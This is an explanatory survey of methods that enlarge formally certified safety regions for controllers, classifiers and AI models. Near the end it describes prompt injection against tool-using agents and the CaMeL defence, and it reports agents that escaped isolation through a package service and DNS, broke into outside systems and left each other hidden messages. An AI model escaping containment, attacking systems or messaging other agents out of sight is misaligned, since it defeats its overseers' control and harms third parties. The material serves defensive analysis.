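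The safety results are weaker evidence for the value of a proof, because SAC with a large penalty was also safe in all 10,000 lane-keeping episodes, without any guarantee. Some of the quadrotor comparisons are also uneven. CBF-RL's barrier function could adjust only the thrust, not the rotation, which is a serious handicap in a flip.

Comparing the two backup policies is the most informative test, because nothing else about the method changes. In lane keeping, the hand-designed policy safely reached the base set from 22.7% of the states on a fine grid, and the learned one from 32.6%. The learned policy failed from about 1% of the states where the hand-designed one succeeded, so the new set doesn't quite contain the old one. In a separate test with a longer horizon than the main experiments (T = 3 seconds), a newly trained policy covered 98.2% of the largest possible safe set, as computed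 on a grid at a single speed.

A full grid is infeasible in ten dimensions, so for the quadrotor Yun and colleagues sampled 3,584 states near the loop. The share of these states from which the backup policy could recover rose from 60% to 84%. Among states just below the ceiling, it rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. These figures cover the states that matter for this manoeuvre and are weak evidence about the rest of the state space.

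Removing the projection layer from the best quadrotor policy after training made it cross the ceiling in every episode. The layer has to stay in place after training, as does a post-shield used during training. Adding the layer to an ordinary tracking policy made that policy safe in every episode, but training with the layer in place reduced the errors by a further 41% to 45%.

On one graphics processor, training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the car and 40 minutes for the quadrotor, and training the task policy took 4.4 and 12.8 hours, respectively. Each decision took 0.34 milliseconds for the car and 0.62 for the quadrotor, well within the 50 and 20 milliseconds available. Adding two walls raised the quadrotor's number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but its decision time rose only to 0.82 milliseconds, and it again stayed safe in every episode.

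### What the proof assumes

The proof requires known dynamics with no randomness. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from the wall, counts as safe but needs 50 metres to stop. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

The theorem also covers every moment along the simulated path, but the program checks only some of them. Chen and colleagues point out that an engineer who knows how fast the path can change can bound the resulting error. The error is small for the quadrotor, whose path can rise at most 2.5 millimetres above the higher of two points 0.02 seconds apart, even at the greatest downward acceleration its motors and gravity can produce (about five times gravity).

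The control rate matters because the system holds each action until the next decision. In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s with a margin of 20 metres is allowed to coast. Coasting for a tenth of a second uses 2 metres of the margin, and the next decision is stricter. If the car coasts for two seconds before the next decision, the margin falls to −20 metres and a crash is unavoidable. Yun and colleagues assume a "sufficiently fast control rate" and use 20 decisions per second for the car and 50 for the quadrotor, but they don't calculate how fast the rate must be for the proof to hold.

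Two smaller gaps also keep the proof from strictly covering the program that ran. The solver satisfies the inequalities only to within a small tolerance. The derivation assumes that the simulated path changes smoothly with its starting point, but the backup policy's action may jump when it switches from the network to the linear controller at the edge of the base set. These gaps probably matter little in the two tasks, since the experiments showed no violations at the times checked.

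### Enlarging the set that the backup policy has to reach

An engineer can enlarge the target instead of raising T. Chen and colleagues prove that two stages of 2 seconds cover the same states as one horizon of 4 seconds. In the braking example, if the target includes every state from which the car can stop in 2 seconds, a car at 20 m/s only has to slow to 10 m/s within 2 seconds.

Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, extend the certified set while the system is running. They store chains of small regions of states, called balls, along simulated backup paths. Each chain must end in the base set or in a ball from an earlier chain. If the balls satisfy certain conditions on their sizes and positions, the backup policy never leaves the combined set and reaches the base set from every ball in finite time. Each new chain can only enlarge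 the set, so every stage has a guarantee, unlike the widening range of starting states in PS2-RL. In simulation, a quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard method. The proof again assumes exact dynamics, and it also assumes a smooth backup controller.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, enlarge the target while the system is still learning its task and its dynamics. At every step, their filter, UPSi, searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the learner's choice, satisfies the constraints and ends in a terminal set, which serves as the base set. This search replaces a fixed backup policy.

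The model is an ensemble of five neural networks. Where the networks disagree, they probably lack data, so the filter compares the variance of their predictions with the variance of the system's noise. If the noise variance is 0.09 and the disagreement adds 0.01, the certainty score is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9. Plans may pass only through states and actions with a score above a threshold. Around each planned state, the filter computes an ellipsoid meant to contain every possible outcome. After each episode, the ellipsoids along successful plans are added to the terminal set, because the system has a way to get from them to the old terminal set.

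| Method | Model | Needed at the start | When the set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Known, no randomness | A certified base set and its controller | Before task learning |
| Uzun and Daş | Known, no randomness | A base set and a smooth backup controller | During operation, with each new chain |
| Frauenknecht and colleagues | Learned, with limited noise | A controller that keeps the system in a safe set, and data from it | During task learning, after each episode |

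Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain all possible outcomes if the model has negligible bias and never underestimates the noise wherever its certainty score is high enough. The proof also needs known limits on how fast the dynamics, noise and certainty score can change. The growth scheme further assumes that the model never gets worse at any state where its certainty score was already high enough. Retraining a neural network doesn't ensure this, and five networks can all give the same wrong answer. In a cart-pole test where the important constants were known, the ellipsoids contained the outcomes of 100,000 simulated runs.

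The learning experiments used a simpler version, and Frauenknecht and colleagues state that its simplifications "break the formal guarantees". For the drone, the ellipsoids covered only 40% of the predicted distribution. The program stored only the starting points of successful plans, removed outliers, and drew a convex shape or an ellipsoid around the rest. That shape can include states from which the filter never found a plan. If the filter fails to find a new plan, it follows the last one, and when that plan runs out, it lets the learner's own action through.

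Learners using UPSi broke fewer constraints during training than those using XMPSC, an earlier filter with the same kind of model, and performed about as well as learners without a filter. On the cart-pole, UPSi failed to find a plan in 0.75% of steps, compared with 7.15% for XMPSC. PS2-RL avoids such failures in theory because its backup action is always available.

UPSi is also far slower than PS2-RL. Each search took 0.04 to 0.10 seconds for a pendulum and 10 to 26 seconds for a drone with 12 state variables, which is much too slow for flight. The hardware and tasks differ between the two, but UPSi also solves a larger problem. Its drone filter chooses nine actions in a row while tracking the uncertainty of a learned model, whereas PS2-RL's projection layer chooses only the next action because the backup policy determines the rest.

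## How the cases compare, and whether they scale

The six cases apply the same loop in such different settings that their results are hard to compare directly. The table shows what each method certifies during training, what it leaves until the end, and how large a problem it has handled.

| Case | What grows | Certified at each stage | Certified only at the end | Size reached | Main assumption |
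|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Region of states | V falls in each new ring | The invariant set inside the final box | 2 state variables, networks with 177 and 342 parameters | Known dynamics |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Region of attraction | Each region, with high probability | Nothing more | 2 state variables, policy with two layers of 32 units | A known limit on how complicated the model's error is |
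| Wu and colleagues | Number of steps | Nothing has to pass | Safety for all K steps from every cell | 12 state variables for 15 steps, 6 for 50 steps | A small ReLU network describes the dynamics exactly |
| Gowal and colleagues | Change allowed to each pixel | Nothing | The final ε around each test image | 12,288 inputs (64 × 64 colour images) | No pixel changes by more than ε |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Safe set and allowed actions | Each new set, with a chosen confidence | Nothing more | 2 state variables | Probabilities are linear in known features |
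| Yun and colleagues | States from which the backup policy reaches the base set | Nothing beyond the fixed base set | Nothing in advance; simulation checks each action at run time | 10 state variables | Known dynamics without randomness |

Only Ledesma Martin and Pauli, Berkenkamp and colleagues, and Hashimoto and colleagues certify every stage, and none of them went beyond two state variables. The methods that leave the intermediate stages unproved handled more. Part of the reason is that certifying every stage takes many proofs instead of one. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Hashimoto and colleagues also had to learn how the system behaves, which made their problem harder. Their experiments used tuned constants in place of the ones in their proofs, so the certificates in the table don't strictly apply to those experiments.

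### What every method needed

In every case, an engineer first had to write down a property that a program can check, such as a limit on position or a class label. The methods enlarge the set where the property provably holds, but they don't help choose the right property.

They also needed a model, because a proof about every case must define the cases. The classifier's cases are just a cube of pixel values, but defining a machine's cases requires a claim about physics, and an error in that claim can invalidate the certificate.

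The guarantee has to start from a set that a simpler argument can certify, such as a small ellipsoid around a resting point or a single unchanged image. The method also needs a way to recover when a check fails, such as retraining the policy, keeping the old certificate or switching to a backup policy.

Retraining isn't always an option. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) consider a regulator who has to certify a vendor's controller exactly as delivered, so only the certificate can change. They train an invertible network, which maps each state to new coordinates and back exactly, to find coordinates in which a plain box is forward invariant. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then tries to prove that every state in the box is still there one step later. Mapped back to the original coordinates, the box becomes a curved invariant set that would have been hard to find directly.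 The researchers found a proven set for all 45 of their test systems, while a method they adapted from related work found none.

### Why small steps do not stay small

Suppose a verifier divides each axis of a region into 200 cells and checks a million cells per second. The table shows how the work grows with the number of state variables. The last two columns show what happens when the region's radius grows by 10%.

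| State variables | Cells | Time to check them all | Volume added by the larger radius | Share of the larger region already certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds | 21% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 27 minutes | 46% | 68% |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 2 years | 77% | 56% |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ years | 214% | 32% |

Checking only the new ring, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do, saves most of the work in two dimensions, where increasing the radius by 10% adds 21% to the certified area. In twelve dimensions, the same increase more than triples the certified volume, so the old proof covers less than a third of the new region. Keeping the added volume to 21% would limit each increase in radius to about 1.6%. Doubling the radius would then take 44 steps instead of 8, and the final region would have 4,096 times the original volume, compared with four times the original area in two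 dimensions.

The outer parts of a region are also the hardest to certify. In the one-variable example, the rings had to be much thinner near the true limit because V barely fell there. The outermost tenth of the radius holds 19% of the volume in two dimensions and 72% in twelve. Halving the width of the cells there multiplies their number by four in two dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

The classifier's 12,288 inputs are consistent with all this because each of its proofs covers only a tiny cube around one picture. The number of cubes of ε = 8/255 needed to cover every possible CIFAR-10 image has about 3,700 digits. A classifier doesn't need that coverage because each image is a separate case, whereas a machine moves from state to state, so its certificate has to cover wherever it may go next.

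### How much better checking saves

Branch and bound avoids the need for a uniform grid, and easy parts of the region pass in a few checks. Older solvers treat the whole problem as a system of logical or algebraic constraints and scale poorly, which Li and colleagues attribute to the solvers' limited use of graphics processors.

*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* compares the two approaches on two systems with two state variables. The older solver dReal, running 48 jobs in parallel, took 1,045 seconds for one proof and 346 for the other. Alpha-beta-CROWN took 20 and 53 seconds on one graphics processor. The paper checks a third system, with ten state variables, only by sampling, and describes proofs for such high-dimensional systems as challenging for both tools. The Lyapunov condition held at all of the roughly 524,000 sampled states in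 the set. An even grid of that many points in ten dimensions would have fewer than four values per coordinate.

Choosing better places to cut can also save a lot of work. Yarbrough and colleagues cut a ReLU network into the pieces on which it is linear, and report listing the pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure compares their program with the slower of two rivals on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden units and 39,835 pieces. Their program took 8 seconds, and the rivals took 350 and 1,212, so it was about 44 times faster than the better rival. On three small networks, one of the rivals was faster. On the largest network, their program listed 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes, while both rivals ran out of time after an hour.

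The number of state variables alone is a poor predictor of how long it takes to obtain a certified Lyapunov function. Yarbrough and colleagues obtained one in 77 seconds for an epidemic model with ten state variables. A robot arm with only four took 3,194 seconds, close to the one-hour limit. Its Lyapunov function had 3,010 pieces, compared with 107 for the epidemic model, and the arm's dynamics also included a neural controller with four layers of 64 units.

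The largest saving in computation comes from a mathematical theorem. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) aim to prove contraction, which means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially fast. For a system with n state variables, they compute lower and upper limits for each entry of an n × n matrix, then must show that a certain measure of the matrix never exceeds zero. The measure is convex, so its largest value occurs at a corner, where every entry is at one of its two limits. A quadrotor with ten state variables has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or more than 10³⁰. A known theorem reduces the number that need checking to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That number still doubles with each additional state variable and would reach about a billion at 30 variables.

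They also rearranged the formula before bounding it. In a one-variable example, the usual form gives limits of −5.75 and 1.5, which are too loose for a proof. The rearranged form has the same value at every point, but its limits are −5 and 0, which are just tight enough. Bound propagation treats each appearance of a variable as independent, so a formula that repeats its variables less often gets tighter limits. With both improvements, Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a quadrotor controller and certified a ten-dimensional contraction region in under ten minutes. However, their definition of a contraction region doesn't require the system to stay inside it, so this is a weaker result than certifying a region of attraction.

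Reusing earlier proofs has helped less. Elsaleh and colleagues got a speed-up of at most 1.9 times. Each new state variable multiplies the number of cells by 200, which outweighs a speed-up of two or even 50.

### The worst case

Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU Lyapunov function V is positive away from the goal is co-NP-complete, and so is checking whether V falls. Their proof helps show that the hard part is finding V's linear pieces. Given the corners of all the pieces, checking that V is positive is easy, because the program only has to evaluate V at each corner. But even counting the pieces is NP-hard. For random networks, the expected number of pieces grows roughly like mᵖ/p!, where m is the number of units and p the number of state variables. With ten state variables, doubling the number of units multiplies this by 1,024. Checking that V falls has the further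 problem that there is no fixed limit on how many times branch and bound may have to cut a piece.

These results describe the hardest networks, and a trained network may not be one of them. The epidemic model's Lyapunov function had 24 hidden units and ten inputs but only 107 pieces. Certified training deliberately produces networks that are easy to check, as IBP does for classifiers, though this lowers their accuracy. So the theory doesn't rule out certifying larger systems, but faster verifiers are unlikely to be enough unless the networks stay easy to verify as they grow.

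### When the weights change

All these savings apply to a network whose weights stay fixed. When training updates the weights, an engineer can recheck the new network, revert to the old one, or limit updates to weights that an earlier proof covers.

Rechecking is the most flexible choice but usually takes the most computation, even when the verifier uses the old proof to decide where to split. Reverting needs no new proof, but it discards whatever the policy learned in the update, and it only helps if the old certificate's assumptions still hold. For example, the old policy may also be unsafe if the machine now carries a heavier load.

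Confining the updates moves the work to before training, but confining them becomes harder as the scope grows. In the one-variable example with u = kx, the certificate for all states with |x| up to r holds for any k between −1.5 and 0.5 − r². If training starts at k = 0 and may move k by the same amount in either direction, the limit on that amount is 0.5 − r², which shrinks as r grows.

| Certified region | Largest safe change to k |
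|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 0.50 | 0.25 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.65 | 0.078 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.70 | 0.01 |

A guarantee that extends almost to the true limit leaves almost no room for learning, so a method that both expands the guarantee's scope and confines its own updates would have to trade scope against room to learn.

### Learning a new task inside a certified region of weights

SafeAdapt, by Anisimov and colleagues, restricts updates to a policy network so that it can learn a new task without becoming unsafe on an old one. An engineer labels an action in a given state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. This requires knowing which actions are dangerous, but not the full dynamics. A state is critical if it has at least one unsafe action, and the policy is safe if its highest-scoring action is safe in every critical state.

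Gradient methods can't use this condition directly because it is either true or false, so the algorithm uses the total probability that the policy gives to the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total is above M/(M + 1), the most probable of them has more than 1/(M + 1), and all the unsafe actions together have less. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the total must exceed 0.75. This test can reject a policy whose most probable action is safe, such as one that gives the safe actions 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 and the unsafe one 0.3.

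The algorithm then searches for the largest box of weights around the old ones, with a separate range for each weight, in which the total stays high enough in every critical state. IBP computes the limits, but it carries ranges of weights through the network instead of ranges of pixels. While the policy learns the new task, the algorithm moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest end. Every policy along the way is therefore safe on the old task without a separate check.

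Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two grid worlds, with ten runs each. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones on a 5 × 5 grid. The new task moves the holes or the apples. EWC is an older method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old task, but it gives no guarantee.

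| Grid world and method | Old task: critical states handled safely | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary updates | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary updates | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
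| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, ordinary updates made the policy unsafe in only 12% of the critical states, yet this ruined 90% of the episodes. SafeAdapt prevented the damage and learned the new task equally well. The result for Poisoned Apple is less impressive, because the agent never ate a poisoned apple on the old task under any method, so the guarantee only changed what the policy would have done in states it didn't reach. All three methods also lost about half of the original reward of 1.96 on the old task, which SafeAdapt's certificate doesn't protect because it covers only safety.

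The guarantee doesn't cover the new task, so the agent may fall into the new holes while it learns. It also assumes that the policy always takes its highest-scoring action, whereas learners usually try random actions too. The engineer must be able to list every critical state, which limits the method to finite problems. Each of these states must also have at least one safe action, which isn't the case for a car driving too fast towards a wall.

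Nothing ensures that the box contains a good policy for the new task. When Anisimov and colleagues enlarged Frozen Lake to 8 × 8 cells, the policy stayed perfectly safe on the old task, but its performance on the new one dropped a little. One possible remedy is to compute a new box around the updated weights, which are also certified, and continue from there. The policy could then move further from where it started, but each repetition would require computing another box.

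### Sampling instead of proving

Sampling avoids much of the problem with dimensions by giving a weaker guarantee. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use sampling to run the whole loop of certifying, enlarging and checking. Their seed is an ellipsoid certified for a linear model of the robot. The program trains a neural policy on a set of simulated runs, then tests it on new runs with random starting states. If a run breaks a limit or earns too little reward, the program adds it to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test from scratch. Once the policy passes, the program lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid and repeats the process. If no policy passes for the longer axis, the program returns to the last policy that passed, fixes that axis at its last successful length, and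 tries the next axis.

A policy that passes the test has, with 99% confidence, at most a 1% chance of failing from a random start in the region. The simplest version of the test requires 459 successful runs in a row, because a policy that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of succeeding in all of them. This number of runs is the same whether the system has two state variables or twelve.

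Curcio and colleagues report that the final region was 6.14 times as large as the seed for a cart-pole with four state variables, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor with twelve. If these are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximize, the two cases show similar growth per dimension, with axes about 57% longer on average in both.

The computational burden moves from checking to training. On 1,000 processor cores, training took 2.5 hours for the cart-pole and 14.3 hours for the quadrotor. Four comparison reinforcement learning methods needed about 10 hours on a single core for the quadrotor, but they failed in 15% to 54% of runs from the enlarged region. The new policies also flew a real quadrotor in an indoor cage, even in wind from a large fan that made the linear controller fail. Policies from the first stage of the curriculum crashed or failed to finish in a detailed flight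 simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving to real hardware. However, the final policies had also trained for much longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the larger region from that of the extra training.

A policy could fail everywhere in the seed and still meet the 1% limit, because the seed makes up only 1/224, or 0.45%, of the quadrotor's final region. This is unlikely, since the seed surrounds the target state and the policies passed a separate check on the original region, but a proof for the larger region would have ruled it out. The statistical claim covers only a limited number of steps in a simulator. It assumes random starting states, so it gives little protection if somebody can choose the starting state. Each retrained policy gets another chance to pass by luck, so a long curriculum would need an error budget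 like the one for shields.

Zanotta and colleagues aim for a stronger claim with SCORE, which estimates the worst case instead of the failure rate. They gave several methods ten minutes each to certify systems of increasing size. Methods that combine neural Lyapunov functions with logical solvers reached between 2 and 10 state variables, an algebraic method called sum-of-squares programming reached 20, and SCORE reached 500. However, the test system was linear, and a standard matrix calculation can prove the stability of a linear system of that size within seconds. The test shows that SCORE can run with 500 state variables, but not that it can certify systems that proof methods cannot handle.

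Sampling for the worst case also gets harder as dimensions increase. Zanotta and colleagues show that, near an ordinary smooth peak, the chance that a sample comes within z of the maximum scales as z^(N/2), where N is the number of state variables. Halving z therefore halves the chance when there are two state variables, but divides it by 2²⁵⁰ when there are 500. In high dimensions, the estimate of the maximum depends heavily on extrapolating from lower values.

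In low dimensions, the statistical method can even accept a smaller region than a proof covers. On an oscillator with two state variables, sum-of-squares programming proved 95% of the true region, while SCORE accepted 83% using the same Lyapunov function. With a simpler function of the kind used in the 500-variable test, SCORE accepted only 37%.

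## Whether staged guarantees could cover large AI models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts them one at a time. An agent is a language model that can also act by calling tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. A staged guarantee for either could grow in at least four ways.

| What grows | Possible seed | What a program could check |
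|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | One prompt | The next token stays the same when the input changes slightly |
| Length of tasks | One action | No action in the sequence breaks a written rule |
| Tools allowed | One tool that can only read one folder | Every call stays within a written permission |
| Settings of use | An isolated computer | Little beyond counts of incidents |

Such a guarantee would again need a checkable property and a mathematical model of the possible cases. A program can check "The drone stays out of this box", but not "The AI gives honest advice", because nobody knows how to write that as a formula. One equation can model a pendulum, but a model for an agent with a web browser would have to include everything the internet might send back.

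The inputs are a problem even without tools. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A certificate can cover infinitely many states of a pendulum because nearby states lead to similar motion, but prompts that look alike may need opposite answers, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

Some researchers therefore prove narrow properties of the model itself, and others prove properties of a small component placed around it. AI companies mostly expand a model's use in stages, based on evidence that isn't a proof.

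### Proofs about the model itself

The LipNeXt image classifiers have more than a billion parameters and still have certificates, so size alone doesn't rule out a proof. But those certificates require a limit on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, and the standard attention layers in language models have no such limit.

An attention layer gives each token a weighted average of the values at other tokens. A function called softmax turns scores into weights, making each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. The weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Suppose a layer averages the values 0, 1 and 2, and each exponentiated score can lie anywhere between 1 and 2. No weight can fall below 1/5, so a verifier that treats the weights separately puts the lowest possible average at 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. The true minimum is 0.75. An average of 0.6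 would require the value 0 to have a weight of 0.6, but its weight can't exceed 0.5.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) show how to find this minimum quickly. They sort the values and give the highest possible scores to the smallest ones and the lowest possible to the rest. Only the cut-off point is unknown, so K tokens require K + 1 checks. In the example, the four candidates are 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no verifier can do better if it knows only the range of each score.

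They tested the bound on small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows what share of the correctly classified images they could certify, with each image cut into 16 patches.

| Task | ε | Earlier bounds | Exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| All ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
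| All ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large, but ReLU networks trained for certification reach 94% on all ten digits at ε = 0.3, ten times the largest change in the last row.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the complete GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 first converts each token into 768 numbers, called its embedding. Zhang, Huang and colleagues examine whether the predicted next token stays the same when each of these numbers may change by up to ε. The last column of the table shows the share of prompts for which neither random sampling nor an attack changed the prediction.

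| ε | Prompts certified | Prompts that survived the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Each of the 50 prompts took about 20 seconds. The method works out how small changes affect the scores of the 20 most likely tokens, adds a margin for error, and checks that the top token still has the highest score. It uses a cruder limit for the other 50,237 tokens. That limit causes most of the drop at ε = 0.002, where the check on the top 20 alone passes for 90% of prompts.

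According to Zhang and colleagues, an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The set that these certificates cover around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt that anyone could type.

These results are also weaker than proofs. Zhang and colleagues call all their certified results sound, but some of the limits come from random samples multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified two cases in which an attack then changed the prediction. They raised the factor to 2, reran the test and found no errors. This is weak evidence because the same test helped to choose the factor. A shield needs fresh data for each check for the same reason. A strict formula for the limits exists, but on a toy transformer with four layers it gave limits about 75 to 2,000 times as large as the sampled ones, and on GPT-2 it would probably certify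 almost nothing.

Computing time also rises quickly with model size. Zhang and colleagues checked whether tokens in the second attention layer keep giving the most weight to the same token. This took about 22 seconds per sample on GPT-2 and 2,700 seconds on a version with 355 million parameters, even though the changes tested on the larger model were only half as large.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) gets strict proofs by rebuilding the model. He trains a GPT-2-sized model with simpler replacements for softmax and the activation function, and removes the normalization layers. For one task, choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark, he then replaces the necessary attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position.

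The part that does the task has only three connections. In 67 seconds, the verifier proved four properties over 1,280 fixed prompts:

- The circuit always makes the same choice as a reference program.
- Irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect the choice.
- Each connection matters for at least one prompt.
- The choice survives every small change to the final internal state.

A computer could check the first two by running the prompts, so the solver is mainly useful for the last one, which covers a continuous set. The rebuilt model also predicts ordinary text slightly worse. Its loss rose from 3.134 to 3.206, which is like choosing among 7% more equally likely tokens at each step.

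An obvious objection is that quotation marks are not what people fear about language models. Somani answers that researchers have to build models they can verify, instead of hoping to verify whatever ordinary training produces. Certified training of controllers and image classifiers supports this view. But his own results suggest that extending a guarantee may be hard, even to a similar task. Choosing the right closing bracket takes essentially the same algorithm as choosing the right closing quotation mark, yet the extracted circuit for brackets was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads. If similar tasks need such different treatment, a guarantee built task by task will grow slowly.

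None of these three works enlarges the scope of a guarantee during training. An engineer could raise ε or add prompts in stages, as with image classifiers, but neither step brings the guarantee closer to covering a property such as honesty.

### A small verified controller for a large planner

A generative motion planner is a network that produces a whole route for a robot, sometimes from a picture and a written instruction. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) handle planners with millions of units, while verifiers can handle only a few hundred. In one test, even a planner with three layers of 256 units was too large to verify, because the boxes computed to bound its trajectories grew without limit although the real trajectories didn't.

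Their method keeps the planner out of the proof:

1. Ask the planner for a route, and discard it if it crosses an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Hold the route fixed and let a small network, the tracking controller, steer the robot along it. The controller sees only how far the robot is from the next few points of the route.
3. For each time step, compute a box that contains every state the robot could reach from a small starting region, under any disturbance up to a set size.
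4. If no box touches an obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal, store the route.
5. At run time, ask the planner for a new route, then follow the stored route closest to it.

The planner's size doesn't affect verification, because the route is already a list of numbers when the verifier starts. The tracking controller has at most 100 units and, in most tests, two layers of eight. It can be this small because it only corrects errors and does not plan the route.

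Certifying one route of 100 steps took about 100 seconds for a wheeled robot and two minutes for a planar drone. Certifying five seconds of flight for a drone with 12 state variables took 36 minutes. Wu and colleagues reached 15 steps with a drone that had 12 state variables, but their problem was harder because they covered a whole start region without a fixed route.

| Planner | Routes sampled | Safe when followed without correction | Safe with the tracking controller |
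|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow matching model | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| Vision-language model | 50 | – | 16% |

With a library of certified routes, all runs from the same starting regions are provably safe because the library excludes every route that failed the check. As a result, the robot often follows a different route from the one the planner just proposed.

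More stored routes make a close match more likely. Suppose each route the planner produces has probability p of being close enough to the desired one. The engineer then needs at most ln(1/α)/p samples to have a close match in the library with probability 1 − α. With p = 5% and α = 5%, that is 60 samples. The theorem assumes that there are no random disturbances and that the nearby routes would also pass the safety check.

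The library also lets the guarantee grow in stages. Nath and colleagues divide a large starting region into cells and look for a certified route from each one. Each time they find one, the guarantee covers another cell, and the earlier certificates stay valid because neither the controller nor the stored routes change. When an obstacle moves, checking all the stored boxes against its new position takes about 0.12 seconds.

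On one route, a million simulations produced only seven collisions, while the verifier's boxes touched the obstacle straight away. Nath and colleagues present this as an advantage over sampling. The verifier would have rejected the route, but a box can touch an obstacle that no trajectory reaches, so only the simulated collisions prove that the route is dangerous.

The main objection is that the proof covers the driving but not the judgement. If a vision-language model misreads its instructions, the robot may travel safely to the wrong place. Nath and colleagues could reply that preventing collisions is worthwhile on its own, which is true for a robot. Collisions are also easy to define, which is less often true of the harm a language-model agent can do.

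### Permissions for language-model agents

An agent's equivalent of an obstacle is a forbidden action, such as sending a private document to a stranger. Attackers can cause this by prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a guard against such attacks.

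Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, and send the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the two items. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy.

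Instructions hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it wasn't given the notes. They can cause the second model to extract an attacker's address, but a policy that allows documents to be sent only to people who already have access will block the email. Like a shield, the guard checks actions and doesn't need a certificate for either language model, though it does rely on the interpreter having no bugs.

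On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognizing each new attack. However, the guarantee covers only where data go and which actions the agent takes. If a deceptive web page leads the agent to write a misleading summary, no policy about tool calls will prevent it.

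The set of allowed tools could grow in stages, but an old certificate may no longer hold once a new tool is added. For example, an agent with one tool for reading private files and another for sending email can leak data, even though either tool alone would be harmless. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and combinations of three or more can also cause problems. CaMeL's labels help because they follow data from one tool to the next, so the policy for sending email can depend on where the text came from.

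Guards also fail when their designers overlook a channel. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes two such cases at OpenAI. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a research model escaped its isolation through an internal service for software packages, reached the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be separate had also used this service to leave each other messages. In September, another agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses.

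A proof that the enclosure was sealed would have needed a list of every way out. If the list had left out DNS, the agent could still have got out even if the proof was correct. A shield can fail in the same way when the environment does something its model leaves out. One response is to add independent barriers, as OpenAI did in two layers after September. Another is to refuse every action that no policy covers, which limits what the agent can do through an overlooked channel but also makes it less useful.

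### OpenAI's three stages

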